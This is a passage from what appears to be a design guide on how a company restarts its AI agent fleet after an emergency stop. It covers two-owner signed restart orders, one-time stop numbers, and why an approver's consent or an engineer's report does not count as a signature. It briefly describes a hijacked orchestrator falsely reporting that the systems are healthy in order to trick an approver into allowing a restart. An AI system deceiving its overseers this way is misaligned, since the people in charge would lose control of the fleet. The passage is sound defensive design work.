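| 3 | Order stock and send email | Suppliers and customers report nothing odd |
| 4 | Edit the company's software, except anything on the stop path | A person has reviewed every change |

Each stage needs its own restart order, signed by two owners. The order names the stage, the fingerprint of the rebuilt software and the one-time number of the stop it clears. That number lets the gateway prevent a restart order for Monday's stop from clearing a new stop that the deputy ordered on Tuesday. A yes-or-no record like Gloamy's can't distinguish between the two stops.

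The team can skip the rebuild after a false alarm if outside records show that nothing went wrong and nobody touched the stop path. Euler similarly restores its system unchanged after a false alarm. Two owners should still sign, because an intruder has reason to disguise a real attack as a false alarm.

### Why an approver's consent is not enough

The finance manager's consent should not count as one of the two signatures, even though he may know more about refunds than either of the original owners and will be at his desk when they are not. He usually decides on one payment at a time, with the amount and the payee in front of him, and approving those payments is not the same as agreeing that the fleet should run. A restart permits thousands of later actions that nobody has yet proposed, most of which he will never see.

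He also sees the fleet mainly through the runtime, so a hijacked orchestrator could falsely report that every system is healthy and prompt him to confirm it. Deceiving him during activation would at worst cause an unneeded halt, but deceiving him during recovery would let the intruder resume operating.

The risk grows with the number of approvers. If the company had ten, each with a 2% chance of falling for such a request, and any one of them could restart the fleet, the chance of a wrong restart would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Letting an approver sign in place of one owner would do less damage, but the second signature would then be only as hard to get as the most gullible approver's.

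He can still provide evidence by comparing the payment company's records with the refunds customers asked for and reporting what he finds to the owners. Howlett's AIGCSEP protocol similarly requires the same or a higher authority to resume what an authority has stopped. The on-call engineer's report is also evidence, not permission to restart, even if the engineer ordered the stop.

### The objection that this slows repair

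Some engineers reasonably object that the person who understands the fault, often the engineer who just fixed it, can't restart the system. The owners may know little about software and sign whatever the engineer gives them. At night, each of the three owners can be reached within ten minutes only 80% of the time, so at least two will be available in about 90% of emergencies. In the other 10%, a repaired fleet stands idle, and waiting five hours until morning would cost $25,000.

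Engineers can do much of the repair without a restart. They can rebuild the software and run it against test accounts behind the test gateway, with no key that works on the live systems. Maple's pause has a similar exception. It can stop everything except a named function, so that the pause doesn't block the fix. The on-call engineer can lift smaller measures alone. If the watchdog has held the refunds because of a busy sale, the engineer can release them after checking the payment company's records, since no owner has ordered a full stop.

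The objection is stronger when owners sign without understanding the repair, because their two signatures then protect against a stolen key but not against a bad fix. The company can ask the engineer to explain in one page what failed, what changed and what evidence from outside the runtime supports the fix. Each owner can then question a different team member about it. This adds perhaps half an hour, or $2,500 of idle time. A company that halts its agents every week for harmless faults would find even that excessive, but it should use smaller holds for those faults and keep the full stop for emergencies.
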